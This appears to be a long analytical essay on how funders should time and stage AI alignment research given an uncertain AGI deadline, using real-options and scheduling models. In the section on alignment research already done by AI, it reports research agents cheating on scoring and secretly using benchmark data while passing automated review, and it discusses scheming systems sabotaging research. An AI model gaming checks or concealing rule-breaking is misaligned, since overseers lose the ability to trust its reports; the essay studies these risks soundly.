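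The argument works only if AI that can do the research arrives some time before the deadline. If Lifland and colleagues are right, it may arrive only months before, and it would then have to get through years of theory in those months.

### Who would pick the work up

Nikola Jurkovic, who works at METR, replied to Nesov that an agenda is useless unless whoever directs the AI workforce chooses to pursue it. He expects that to be the leaders of AI companies, or AI systems those leaders defer to. If they don't respect an agenda, early work on it will probably be wasted. He therefore argues that researchers should put much of their effort into building credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work would help. He says they should also prepare to supervise AI agents themselves, since companies may want experts for this and will prefer people with recognized credentials.

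Jurkovic would also postpone engineering-heavy projects until engineering takes little effort compared with other work. He admits that this conflicts with his first point, because working software may be what convinces a company that an agenda is serious.

John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, thinks company leaders matter much less. Several companies have similar models, and as long as one of them keeps selling access, outsiders can direct near-frontier AI at any agenda they like. In his view, researchers need to be skilled at using AIs productively to do research.

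Lucas Teixeira answered that companies would keep most of their computing power for their own research once AI could automate it. He added that finishing an agenda sooner doesn't help if dangerous AI also arrives sooner. Thane Ruthenis suspected that companies would eventually stop selling their best models to the public, perhaps when the models became too useful for cyberattacks, or would sell them only to large, wealthy customers. A 90-day lag behind the leaders is tolerable at today's pace, but if progress accelerates, it could become as large as the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

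Events since then partly support both sides. Outsiders can still use very strong models, and OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to the most advanced models in ChatGPT. But in August 2026 the company restricted its Astra model to higher-security research environments, even for its own staff, after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

The larger difference may be how much AI each side can afford. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000, roughly the yearly cost of one small research team in the earlier example. Wentworth doubts that computing power will limit alignment research, which is plausible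 for a theory that needs mostly thought and proofs. Research that requires training many models would depend far more on a company's goodwill.

### What an unfinished agenda is worth

Charbel-Raphaël, another participant in the debate, accepts that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better for a future AI researcher than nothing. He still guesses that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. Deep theory takes time away from monitoring, tests or policy. The theory may also be misguided, and handing it to AI systems could then entrench a bad idea. He also suspects motivated reasoning, since Nesov's argument gives theorists a reason to continue what they were already doing.

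The factor of ten is a guess with no data behind it, but an example shows what it would imply. Under the memoryless deadline with a median of five years, people have a 25% chance of finishing a ten-year project. If the team could hand the project over after three years, and AI systems then needed one more year, the handoff could rescue the project in cases where the deadline falls between years four and ten. The chance of that is 32%.

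| Chance that the handoff works | Chance that the project pays off | Break-even multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 3.5 |
| 10% | 28% | 3.1 |
| 50% | 41% | 2.1 |
| 100% | 57% | 1.5 |

The possibility of a handoff barely changes the decision if an unfinished agenda is worth only a tenth of a finished one, but changes it a lot if the handoff is as likely as not to work. It also matters when good enough AI arrives. If the team has to wait until year six to hand over, even a handoff that is certain to work raises the chance of a payoff only to 38%.

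### How much research AI could do in late 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in to steer the agents at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

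In November, a second OpenAI report under the same title estimated how often agents succeeded without intervention. EconoTimes gives the figures. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Rates also varied by type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

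OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better choices could explain some of the improvement. The success rates are also far below what handing over a whole project would require. If each four-to-eight-hour task succeeds 35% of the time and failures are independent, an agent would complete five in a row only about once in 190 attempts. In practice, agents can retry and people can correct them, but then the project still needs people who understand it.

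Progress at Anthropic looks similar. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

Outside the companies, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. As of November 2026, none had met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure, so a funder should expect any such result to go out of date quickly.

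For a long project, the most important ability is choosing what to try next. By August, very little of what agents wrote at OpenAI was high-level planning. Researchers there told the company that agents had poor research judgment and produced "AI slop". They sampled the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited those to people, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had no confidence of keeping an edge in ideas.

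Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, also separates engineering from research, which includes deciding what to pursue. According to gentic.news's summary of its figures, the best model picked a better next step than the human researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Picking the next step in a session that a person has already set up is easier than picking a research program. Even so, a planner should not assume that deciding what to pursue will remain a human job for ten years.

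### Alignment research that AI has already done

Two sets of experiments tested AI on alignment research. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one. The problem is an analogy for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the stronger model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full ability.

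Two human researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude, which could share findings on a forum, reached 0.97 after five more days. The copies worked far more hours, 800 in total against perhaps 110 for the two people if they worked eight-hour days, but their run cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The Decoder reported that the gain disappeared when Anthropic moved from small test models to a production model. The agents had also cheated on the scoring in ways the researchers had not expected. Anthropic nevertheless concluded in its technical report that automated research is already practical where outcomes can be scored numerically, and that the hard part is now designing evaluations that agents can't overfit.

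The second study had better results outside its original setting. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten known faults, one at a time. The faults included deception, flattery of the user and obedience to prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. The methods significantly reduced the faults and also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But some methods broke the rules, for example by secretly using benchmark data, and still passed the automated review required before each method could run.

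This is good evidence that AI can finish a well-specified project, but the work Nesov wants to hand over is not well specified. People already knew what the ten faults were and how to measure them. There is no benchmark for a theory of when an agent's goals survive as it builds a successor, and choosing what to measure is much of the work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how people direct research agents that create benchmarks, and found that people were still pivotal for ideas. It also found that agents could not reliably locate reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what the task intended.

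### Whether anyone could check the result

Some critics reject handing the research to AI because the AI might itself be misaligned. A scheming system, one that covertly pursues its own goal, could sabotage the work or hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), takes this danger seriously but thinks there is a real chance of automating the research safely. He thinks much depends on whether people can evaluate what the AI produces.

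Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. Experiments can test some claims, and formal methods such as mathematical proof can establish others. He reserves the term "conceptual research" for work where neither helps much. Einstein's relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count under this definition because it made testable predictions. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating testable alignment research, partly because companies will want AI to do other sciences that raise the same problems of evaluation. He is more worried about work that resembles philosophy, where people have a poor record of telling good answers from bad ones.

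A reader of the essay replied that people can't fully check even testable work. They can usually check an AI reviewer's claim that a paper is missing a specific important idea, but not a claim that nothing is missing.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automating alignment research could lead developers to release a misaligned system by accident, even if no agent is scheming. Alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, and agents' mistakes on them may be harder to spot than people's. Developers could combine the results into a safety assessment that looks convincing but is badly wrong.

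This is a serious problem for Nesov's argument, because the agendas he most wants to hand over are among the hardest to check. Theorists can reduce the problem by turning vague questions into exact definitions, conjectures and predictions, which may be the most useful thing they can do before a handoff. Mis-Understandings, a pseudonymous participant in the debate, concluded that if AI help is close, the most valuable products of early research are a way to verify an approach and evidence of whether it can work.

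### Steps that speed up and steps that don't

AI already speeds up coding, running experiments and proving theorems, and it can search the literature faster than any person. But checking its work takes time. On October 6, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal versions that a computer can check. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument, and revised fourteen others. A proof checker rules out sign errors in a formal proof, but it can't establish whether the theorem describes the AI system people are worried about.

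Other steps take years even with AI's help. Collecting the data for a twenty-year study of how chatbots affect children takes twenty years, although AI might analyze the data in an afternoon. In the debate over Nesov's post, the commenter avturchin made this point about research on aging, where long records started early may be the most useful thing people can leave to AI. Trust between governments, a reputation for honest evaluation and a generation of experienced supervisors also take years to build.

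The steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how quickly a project can finish. Suppose six years of work remain, of which four are coding, proofs and reading, and two are judging results, waiting for data and persuading a developer to use them. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the project takes 0.4 + 2 = 2.4 years. Even if AI does that part instantly, the project still takes two years. Anthropic has already met this limit. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, published by The Next Web, reports that human review of the code became the constraint as Claude wrote more of it.

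Speeding up an alignment project also helps only if the deadline moves closer by less than the time saved. AI helps with capabilities research as well as alignment research, and METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving almost twice as fast.

### A handoff test for long projects

Any applicant can say that AI will finish the project, so a funder can ask what the team could hand over after one, three and five years, who would take it on, and how someone would check the resulting work. For the theory of whether an agent's goals survive, good answers might look like this.

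| Year | What the team could hand over | Who would take it | How to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open questions, failed definitions with the reasons they failed, and several solved small cases | The team itself, using public models | Hold back the answers to some solved cases and compare |
| 3 | Exact definitions and conjectures, with predictions about small trained models | A second research group with its own computing budget | A proof checker for the theorems, new experiments for the predictions |
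| 5 | A proposed rule for building successor systems, with the conditions under which it should fail | A developer's safety team that has already agreed to try it | Outside evaluators build systems by the rule and try to break them |

"Our notes" is a weak answer if only the founders can follow them at year three. Naming "the leading AI company" as the recipient is also weak unless someone there has shown interest. A second AI system's approval is not an adequate check, since rule-breaking methods got through automated review in the August experiments.

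Some good projects will fail the test. A program that trains students will fail, for example, because no AI system can take over a half-trained student. The funder should give the program no extra credit for a handoff and judge it by its chance of producing results before the deadline, as in the earlier calculations. A long study of children would do better, because each year's data are useful to whoever continues it.

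The funder can also rehearse the handoff every year instead of relying on the applicant's answers. The team gives its notes to the best model available and to a capable outside researcher, and neither may ask the founders for help. Agent work cost $22 an hour in Anthropic's April experiment, so a hundred hours at that rate would cost $2,200. If the researcher makes progress and the model doesn't, the notes are probably good and the AI is not ready. If both fail, the team should explain its existing work better before doing more. If the model produces something that the team had not thought of and can verify, the funder has a reason to raise the estimated chance of a successful handoff. In the example above, raising it from 10% to 50% would lower the break-even multiple from 3.1 to 2.1.

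## Starting now, starting small or waiting

The break-even multiples were calculated as if a funder had to either fund a long project at full size now or reject it. A funder can also pay for a small first step, or wait and decide later. Economists call this flexibility a real option, meaning the right, but not the obligation, to start, expand, delay or abandon a project when more is known. The name comes from stock options, which give their owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price.

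### The value of waiting

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, ask how a government should decide whether to build a canal through Everglades National Park. The government should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin, because the canal would permanently damage the park's ecology, whereas a government that waits can still build it next year.

Their model gives the size of the margin. A project costs F and would be worth V if the investor paid for it today, but V rises and falls at random. An investor who waits can still invest if V rises, and loses nothing if it falls. If V has no trend, the investor should pay only once

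V/F ≥ ε/(ε − 1), where ε is the positive solution of ½σ²ε(ε − 1) = ρ

Here σ² is the variance of the yearly percentage change in V, and ρ is the interest rate. If both are 0.02, then ε = 2, and the investor should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. When the project is worth exactly what it costs, the right to invest in it later is still worth 25 cents for every dollar of cost.

Research has the same two features, because a funder cannot recover the years a team spends on a wrong theory and can usually postpone hiring the team. But a funder who waits for certainty will wait too long, because the information investors wait for gets better but is never complete, as Dixit and Pindyck (1994) point out in the book that gave the first detailed account of this approach.

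A deadline makes waiting less attractive. McDonald and Siegel also consider a project whose value can drop to zero at a random date, with the same chance every year, as with a memoryless deadline. This has the same effect as adding the hazard rate to the interest rate. With a median deadline of five years, ρ rises from 2% to 15.9%, and the investor should go ahead once the project is worth about 1.3 times its cost instead of twice its cost.

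### Projects that take years to finish

That model assumes that the investor receives V on the day of payment. *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, 1985) studies projects that pay nothing until they are complete and that nobody can rush. Its example is a $6 million factory on which the builder can spend at most $1 million a year. Each payment buys the right to make the next one, and the builder can stop at any point.

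In their main case, the builder should start only if a finished factory would be worth at least $11.0 million today, about twice the present value of the spending. The threshold for continuing falls to $5.2 million once half the money is spent, and to $1.8 million when $1 million is left to spend. If a finished factory would be worth $8 million today, the builder should therefore keep funding a half-built one but not start a new one. A planner in the rolling-horizon trap also rejects new projects that they would support if the projects were half done. This is reasonable in itself, because a half-done project is a better investment. The planner's mistake is to keep applying a forecast that no longer deserves trust.

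In this model, a high cost of delay makes an early start more attractive but also reduces what the factory will be worth by the time it is ready. When Majd and Pindyck doubled the yearly cost of delay from 6% to 12%, the factory value required to start rose from $11.0 million to $12.8 million. Similarly, a closer deadline makes slow research more urgent to start but less likely to finish in time.

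Uncertainty normally favors waiting, but a long enough delay between starting and finishing can reverse this. In *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000) model an electric utility that must meet unpredictable demand for power. If a plant takes one year to build, more uncertainty leads the utility to build later. If it takes eight years, more uncertainty leads the utility to build slightly earlier, because waiting until demand has clearly risen would leave it short of power for eight years. They report that Bar-Ilan and Strange (1996) found a similar effect on timing in a standard model of irreversible investment.

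A long delay also gives the investor time to reconsider. *Investment under uncertainty with implementation delay* puts a value on the right to abandon a project before it is finished, which limits the loss if the news is bad. An investor who has not started has no equivalent way to catch up if the news is good.

The reversal does not always hold. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, reworked the 1996 model and found that with long delays, moderate uncertainty encourages investment but high uncertainty discourages it. Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, found that the usual result fails if the investor can undo enough of the project or if its value grows fast enough. Alignment researchers can change topics more easily than a utility can move a power station, so their projects may be reversible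 enough for this exception to apply. None of these models shows how uncertain a funder has to be before an early start makes sense.

### Learning by starting

In Majd and Pindyck's model, the builder learns nothing about the factory's value by building it. *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) assumes that the work itself produces this information. For example, an oil company can pay for a seismic test before deciding whether to build a rig. The test doesn't change how much oil is there, but it is worth buying if it is cheap and could reveal that the site is much better than average, even if the company expects to lose money on the average site.

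For research, they assume that all the benefits come at the end, that the funder can stop at any time, and that uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost. If the standard deviation of the final benefit is more than about 1.25 times the expected cost of finishing, the funder should continue even when the expected benefit is zero. The funder will stop most such projects early, and the few that turn out very well will cover the cost of the rest.

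These results seem to conflict with McDonald and Siegel's because the two concern information from different sources. Waiting is enough when the information will arrive whatever the funder does, but it teaches the funder nothing when only the research can produce it. Alignment research involves both kinds. A funder can learn what the next generation of models looks like by waiting, but somebody has to try proving theorems with a new definition of an agent's goals to find out whether the definition is any good.

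### An illustrative agenda

Suppose a research agenda takes ten years and has a 20% chance of being sound. If it is sound and finished before the deadline, it does as much good as 3,000 researcher-years of ordinary work. The deadline is memoryless with a median of five years, so the hazard rate h is 0.139 per year. The probability S(t) that the deadline has not arrived by year t is 76% at two years, 50% at five and 25% at ten.

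The first plan commits 20 people at once and keeps them on the agenda until they finish or the deadline arrives.

1. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.25 × 3,000 = 150 researcher-years.
2. Each person works for an expected (1 − 0.25)/h = 5.4 years, because the deadline may cut the work short. Twenty people cost 108 researcher-years.
3. The plan nets 150 − 108 = 42.

The second plan pays five people for two years to find out whether the agenda is sound, and adds 15 more only if it is.

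1. The expected benefit is still 150, assuming that five people can do the first two years' work as fast as twenty.
2. The test costs 5 × (1 − 0.76)/h = 8.7 researcher-years.
3. The other eight years cost 20 × (0.76 − 0.25)/h = 73, but the funder pays for them only one time in five, so the expected cost is 14.7.
4. The plan nets 150 − 8.7 − 14.7 = 127.

Staging therefore adds 85 researcher-years. About 26 come from using fewer people in the first two years, and 59 from stopping if the agenda fails the test. Even if the small team made no progress beyond the test, so that the project finished in year twelve, the plan would still net 89 researcher-years.

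The third plan is to wait five years and then do the same two-stage project. Because the deadline is memoryless, the project would still be worth 127 at that point, but there is only a 50% chance of getting there, so waiting is worth 63.

If AI doubles the speed of research after year five, a team that waits until then to start a ten-year project finishes at the end of year ten instead of year fifteen. A team that starts the same project now also benefits from the speedup and finishes earlier, halfway through year eight instead of at the end of year ten.

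| Plan | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people at once | 150 | 108 | 42 |
| Small start now, then 20 people if sound | 150 | 23 | 127 |
| Wait five years, then start small | 75 | 12 | 63 |
| Small start now, research speed doubles after year 5 | 212 | 20 | 192 |
| Wait five years, research speed doubles after year 5 | 150 | 8 | 142 |

Roberts and Weitzman's point is clearer with a shorter deadline. If the median is three years, committing 20 people at once would lose 18 researcher-years, so a funder who considered only the whole project would reject it, even though starting small would still produce a net gain of 42 researcher-years.

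### When waiting wins

Waiting can be the better choice if a small test is impossible. Suppose the only way to start is with 20 people, but another group will eventually establish whether the agenda is sound and publish the answer. A funder should then be willing to wait up to eight years rather than commit the 20 people now. If the five-person test is available, waiting is worthwhile only if the other group will publish within about five weeks, because the test needs so few people and waiting uses up time before the deadline.

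A much larger speed-up from AI also favors waiting. In the example, research after year five has to become more than 12 times as fast for waiting to be better. Even at 20 times, waiting nets 279 and starting now nets 273, so the funder gains very little by waiting and risks the speed-up never coming. These figures also assume that the deadline does not move, although faster AI research could bring it closer.

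The staff may also have more valuable work to do first. If AI will double research speed and the people on the agenda could spend the next five years on work more than four times as valuable as usual, the funder should wait. Someone who knows how to build monitors for models that are already attacking computer systems could easily have such work, but a mathematician who would need two years to learn how is less likely to.

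The most plausible reason to wait is that people may choose better agendas once they know more about the AI they are dealing with. If waiting five years raised the chance of picking a sound agenda from 20% to more than 39%, waiting would be better even without faster research. With the doubling in research speed, 27% would be enough.

### Ord's account of early and late work

In his 2014 essay, Ord used the term "nearsightedness" for the risk of choosing the wrong agenda by starting too early. He thought it could reduce the value of early research by more than 90%, and avoiding a loss that large would easily justify waiting in the example.

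Ord contrasted this with three kinds of early work. Course setting means finding out whether the field is going in the wrong direction, and it helps more the sooner people correct the mistake. Self-improvement includes education and better-run organizations, whose benefits last for the rest of a career or longer. Growth means getting more money or people for later. Ord thought an extra hour spent building a movement early on, before it has recruited most of the people who are easy to interest, could well produce a hundred hours of later work.

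Money, skilled people and political influence are useful because nobody has to decide in advance how to use them. So Ord recommended more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade, and more research on specific risks after that. He allowed some early research where it would show whether a risk was credible, attract academics or help a movement raise funds. After writing the essay, he added Cotton-Barratt's argument for doing some direct work early as a hedge.

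The decade Ord was writing about ended in 2024. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, which left at least 25 years to build a field and then use it. A funder who expects the deadline in about five years is no longer nearsighted about the systems that matter most, because they will probably resemble current ones. Direct work on those systems is now timely. Ord's 2014 argument still applies if the deadline is late, because AI might work quite differently by then.

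Growing the field can also be worthwhile under a short forecast if recruiting is as productive as Ord suggested. Suppose an hour of recruiting produces a hundred hours of work, spread evenly over twenty years. Under the five-year memoryless deadline, about 34 of those hours would be done before the deadline. But Ord proposed the hundred-hour figure when the field was tiny, and a funder should not assume it for the next recruiting program.

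### How fast to spend the money

Cook and Corlouer modeled the question of timing with one funder who controls all the money for AI safety. Each year the funder can save, pay for research, or pay for influence over AI developers. Savings grow, while research and influence accumulate with diminishing returns to spending in any one year and lose value over time. Influence fades much faster than research, with a half-life of 2.8 years in their main estimates, because the developers that the funder has won over may fall behind others.

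Together, research and influence determine how prepared people are, and the chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness. The funder chooses the spending plan that maximizes

U = ∫ p(t) Q(t) e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, Q(t) is the chance of success if it does, and d is a discount rate of 2% for other catastrophes. Cook and Corlouer solved this for three median arrival dates and three levels of difficulty. In the easy case, people would have a 25% chance of success if AGI arrived immediately. The chance is 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard one. The table shows roughly what share of its capital the funder should spend each year until 2030.

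| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

All nine rates are higher than funders' spending rate at the time. The hard row changes most because of the S-shaped curve. When success is unlikely, a little more preparation achieves almost nothing, so a funder with plenty of time should save until it can afford enough to reach the steep part of the curve, but saving is pointless if time is short.

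These rates depend on guesses. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook says he thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". When he varied nearly all of them at random, the best constant rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. An earlier model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, never produced a best rate above 5%, even for an early arrival, and its author admitted that the model was wrong.

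Several of the model's inputs are out of date. It started with $4 billion for AI safety, based on fortunes of about $32 billion, including Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion. His company, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks after the paper came out. The model also assumed that money in the effective altruism community was growing by 20% a year. In this model, a poorer funder should save more, but forecasts now put AGI sooner, which favors spending sooner. Cook and Corlouer cited a Metaculus median of 2040 for AGI, and their curve put very little probability on the first few years. For a funder who accepts the November 2026 forecasts, even the 2030 column probably allows too much time.

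The model also leaves out most of what AI might do for research, and it assumes that spending cannot change the arrival date. More importantly for a choice between short and long projects, it assumes that research adds to preparedness as soon as the funder pays for it. A funder can therefore use the main model to decide how quickly to spend, but not whether to fund a monitor or a theory that takes ten years to develop.

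Their second model is closer to that choice. It separates things that grow, such as skills, people and trust, from direct work that soon goes out of date, such as adding safety features to current systems. If the median arrival date is 2040 or 2050, the funder should at first use up at most about 3% of its capacity a year on direct work, compared with 5–10% if the median is 2030. But in every case the heaviest effort starts after the most likely arrival date, because capacity is still growing quickly. One reader of Cook and Corlouer's post wondered whether such an odd conclusion was a reason to reject the model. It is at least a reason not to follow the model when an early arrival would find people unprepared.

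### Where the method fails

Option models were built for things that people buy and sell. Majd and Pindyck assume that the builder knows what a finished factory would be worth, and warn that this may be difficult or impossible to estimate. Nobody buys or sells theories of alignment, so the 3,000 researcher-years in the example are a guess, and any estimate of their volatility would be too. A funder can instead ask how valuable a successful agenda must be to justify the investment. The small start breaks even at about 470 researcher-years, while committing 20 people at once breaks even at about 2,160. A funder who doesn't know whether the value is 1,000 or 5,000 can therefore still approve the small start.

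A project can start too small to produce useful evidence. The example assumes that five people will know after two years whether the agenda is sound. Suppose their test passes only half of the sound agendas and a quarter of the unsound ones. The staged plan then nets 44, barely more than committing everyone at once. Before paying for a first stage, a funder should ask which result would end the project, and how likely that result is if the idea is bad. A plan that only predicts progress doesn't answer this, because almost any two years of research could be described as progress.

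Results may also come late. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) models competing investors who learn only after a delay whether their research has worked. If the delay is long enough, the investors alternate between investing and pausing. Pausing can be sensible for an investor with cash reserves, but a research group that goes a year without money for salaries may disband before the results arrive.

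In Majd and Pindyck's model, a builder can stop work and resume it later at no cost. But fusion researchers who left when budgets fell often did not return, and an option is worth nothing if the people needed to use it have gone. In the example, the funder needs 15 more capable researchers in year two. If there is only a 50% chance of finding them, and the project can't continue without them, the staged plan nets 59 instead of 127. The funder also has to keep money available for them through the intervening reviews.

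Waiting has the same weakness. If there is a 50% chance that nobody will be able to take up the agenda in five years, the value of waiting falls from 63 to 32. Keeping two people working on the subject until then would take about seven researcher-years, allowing for the chance that the deadline comes first. If that were enough to ensure that someone could take up the agenda, it would be worth more than four times the effort.

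## Ordering projects when the deadline is unknown

A small team can usually work on only one project at a time, so whichever project it puts first delays the others. Suppose a team has a one-year project worth 1 unit and a ten-year project worth 10, and a result counts only if the team finishes it before the deadline. The deadline is memoryless, with a median of five years.

If the team does the short project first, it has an 87.1% chance of finishing it and a 21.8% chance of also finishing the long one, in year 11. The expected value is 0.871 × 1 + 0.218 × 10 = 3.05. If it does the long project first, the expected value is 0.25 × 10 + 0.218 × 1 = 2.72. The short project should go first, even though both are worth the same per year of work.

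### A score for each project

Ten projects can be ordered in more than three million ways, but a planner doesn't have to compare them all. *Scheduling Independent Tasks on Parallel Processors* (Rothkopf, 1966) gives an optimal rule for ordering tasks on one processor when losses from waiting are discounted at a constant rate. A memoryless deadline has the same effect as this discounting, so the rule applies there too.

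Weber (2013), in *Bandit Processes and Index Policies*, derives the rule by swapping neighbors. Let v be a project's value, p its duration in years and λ the hazard rate. If the team starts project i at time t and then does project j, the two together are worth

e^(−λt) × [vᵢ e^(−λpᵢ) + vⱼ e^(−λ(pᵢ + pⱼ))]

Swapping them changes only the first term in the brackets, to vⱼ e^(−λpⱼ), and the vⱼ in the last term to vᵢ. The projects before and after them start at the same times as before. Project i should therefore go first if it has the higher score, where

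score = v e^(−λp) / (1 − e^(−λp))

The starting time t cancels, so the same comparison holds anywhere in the list. If the list is not in order of score, the team can improve it by swapping two neighbors.

The fraction in this formula is the odds of finishing before the deadline, so a project's score is its value times those odds. The score also equals the total value the team could expect to complete if it repeated the project until the deadline. The one-year project scores 6.7 and the ten-year project scores 3.3. The ten-year project would have to be worth more than about 20 to go first.

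| Median deadline | Value at which the ten-year project goes first |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 35 |
| 5 years | 20 |
| 20 years | 12 |

As the deadline moves further away, this value falls toward 10 but never below it, because ten one-year projects fit into the same ten years.

### Uncertain durations and early tests

Nobody knows exactly how long a research project will take. *Minimizing the Expected Weighted Number of Tardy Jobs in Stochastic Flow Shops* (Boxma and Forst) shows that under a memoryless deadline, the planner can average the chance of finishing over the possible durations and use that average in the score. If the long project is equally likely to take 5 or 15 years, its chance of finishing in time is 31% instead of 25%, and it goes first if it is worth more than about 15. If it is equally likely to take 10 or 20 years, it has to be worth more than about 36 to go first. The planner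 therefore has reason to avoid projects that tend to overrun, but not projects whose duration is merely uncertain.

Pinedo (1983), in *Stochastic Scheduling with Release Dates and Due Dates*, studied projects whose durations are memoryless, meaning that past work does not bring the finish any closer. Boxma and Forst explain that a team should rank such projects by value divided by average duration, whatever the forecast for their common deadline. A search for a single insight might be memoryless in this way. Most projects make some progress each year, so the deadline forecast usually matters.

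The simple score also assumes that the team finishes whatever it starts. The Gittins index extends the method to projects that a team can pause or drop as it learns more. For each project, the planner chooses the stopping rule that maximizes the expected value divided by the chance that the deadline arrives during the work. Weber gives the example of dividing research time among open problems.

An early test can change the order of the whole list, as well as making a small start attractive. Suppose the ten-year project resembles the earlier agenda, with a 20% chance that its central idea is sound and a two-year test to find out. If the project is worth 50 when the idea is sound and nothing otherwise, its expected value is still 10. A team that commits to all ten years should therefore do the short project first. A team that stops if the test fails will do the remaining eight years only one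 time in five. The chance that the deadline arrives during its work is 24% for the test plus about 10% for the remaining years. The long project's score is then 2.5 / 0.34, or about 7.3, so it goes first.

### How short projects can keep a long one waiting

In practice, new short projects keep appearing because each new AI model needs tests and each new kind of attack needs a monitor. If a new one-year project worth 1 appears every year, each will score 6.7, and a ten-year project worth less than 20 will never start, which computer scientists call starvation.

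Postponing a long project indefinitely can be the right choice, even though it looks like the rolling-horizon trap. Under a forecast with a median of five years, a team that does one-year projects until the deadline can expect to complete 6.7 units of work. If it first does a ten-year project worth 10 units and then returns to short ones, it can expect only 4.2. If the long project is worth less than 10 units, no deadline forecast would justify doing it first. If it is worth 15, postponing it forever is correct under the five-year forecast but would be wrong under a forecast with a median of twenty years.

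The answer also assumes that short results last. If they lose half their usefulness every five years, the rate used earlier, a short result's score falls by half to 3.4, and a ten-year project worth 10 that does not go out of date is almost as good. If they lose half every two years, their score is 1.9 and the long project should go first. A planner who counts tests of old models as if they still worked will therefore give long projects too few resources. Ignoring what short results do before the deadline is the opposite mistake, since a monitor that stops a real attack in 2027 has been useful even if it is obsolete by 2029.

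Short projects may also become less valuable as the team finishes the best ones. If each is worth 10% less than the one before, the team should do seven of them and then start the ten-year project. A planner can check for this decline by looking at what last year's short projects achieved, rather than assuming that this year's will be as valuable as the first.

Finally, the planner's forecast may be out of date. Under the earlier mixture of three forecasts with a tail for late dates, the ten-year project must be worth about 19 to go before a one-year project at the start, but only about 14 after ten quiet years. If it is worth 16, the team should postpone it in 2026 but start it in 2036.

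This example also shows a limit of the scoring rule. When the hazard rate is not constant, the starting time no longer cancels, so the better order for two projects can depend on when the team reaches them. *There are No Undiscovered Priority Index Sequencing Rules* (Rothkopf and Smith, 1984) proves that such scores give the best order for only two kinds of delay cost, linear and exponential. Rothblum and Rothkopf (1994) later showed that recalculating the scores as time passes does not extend the method to other kinds. A planner with a mixed forecast therefore has to compare whole orders, but six projects have only 720, which a computer can check instantly.

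New jobs cause a further problem if the team can't interrupt its work. In *On Rothkopf and Smith's Statement Regarding Optimal Priority Assignment*, Veklerov (1989) found that with exponential delay costs, the best priorities then depend on how often new jobs arrive, so fixed scores are not enough. A team that can pause its long project for an emergency loses much less by starting that project.

### Doubling when there are no probabilities

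Some planners will not trust any probabilities for the deadline. Computer scientists have studied a similar problem with contract algorithms, programs that must be given their running time in advance and may produce nothing useful if stopped early. A ten-year research project with no intermediate results is much like a contract algorithm.

For a program that gives a result only at the end of its allotted time, Russell and Zilberstein (1991), in *Composing Real-Time Systems*, proposed running it repeatedly and doubling the time allowed for each run. Runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 years end after 1, 3, 7 and 15 years. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run ends. If the deadline arrives just before the end of year 15, the longest finished run is the four-year one, slightly more than a quarter of the time elapsed. After the first year, the longest finished run is always at least a quarter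 of the time elapsed.

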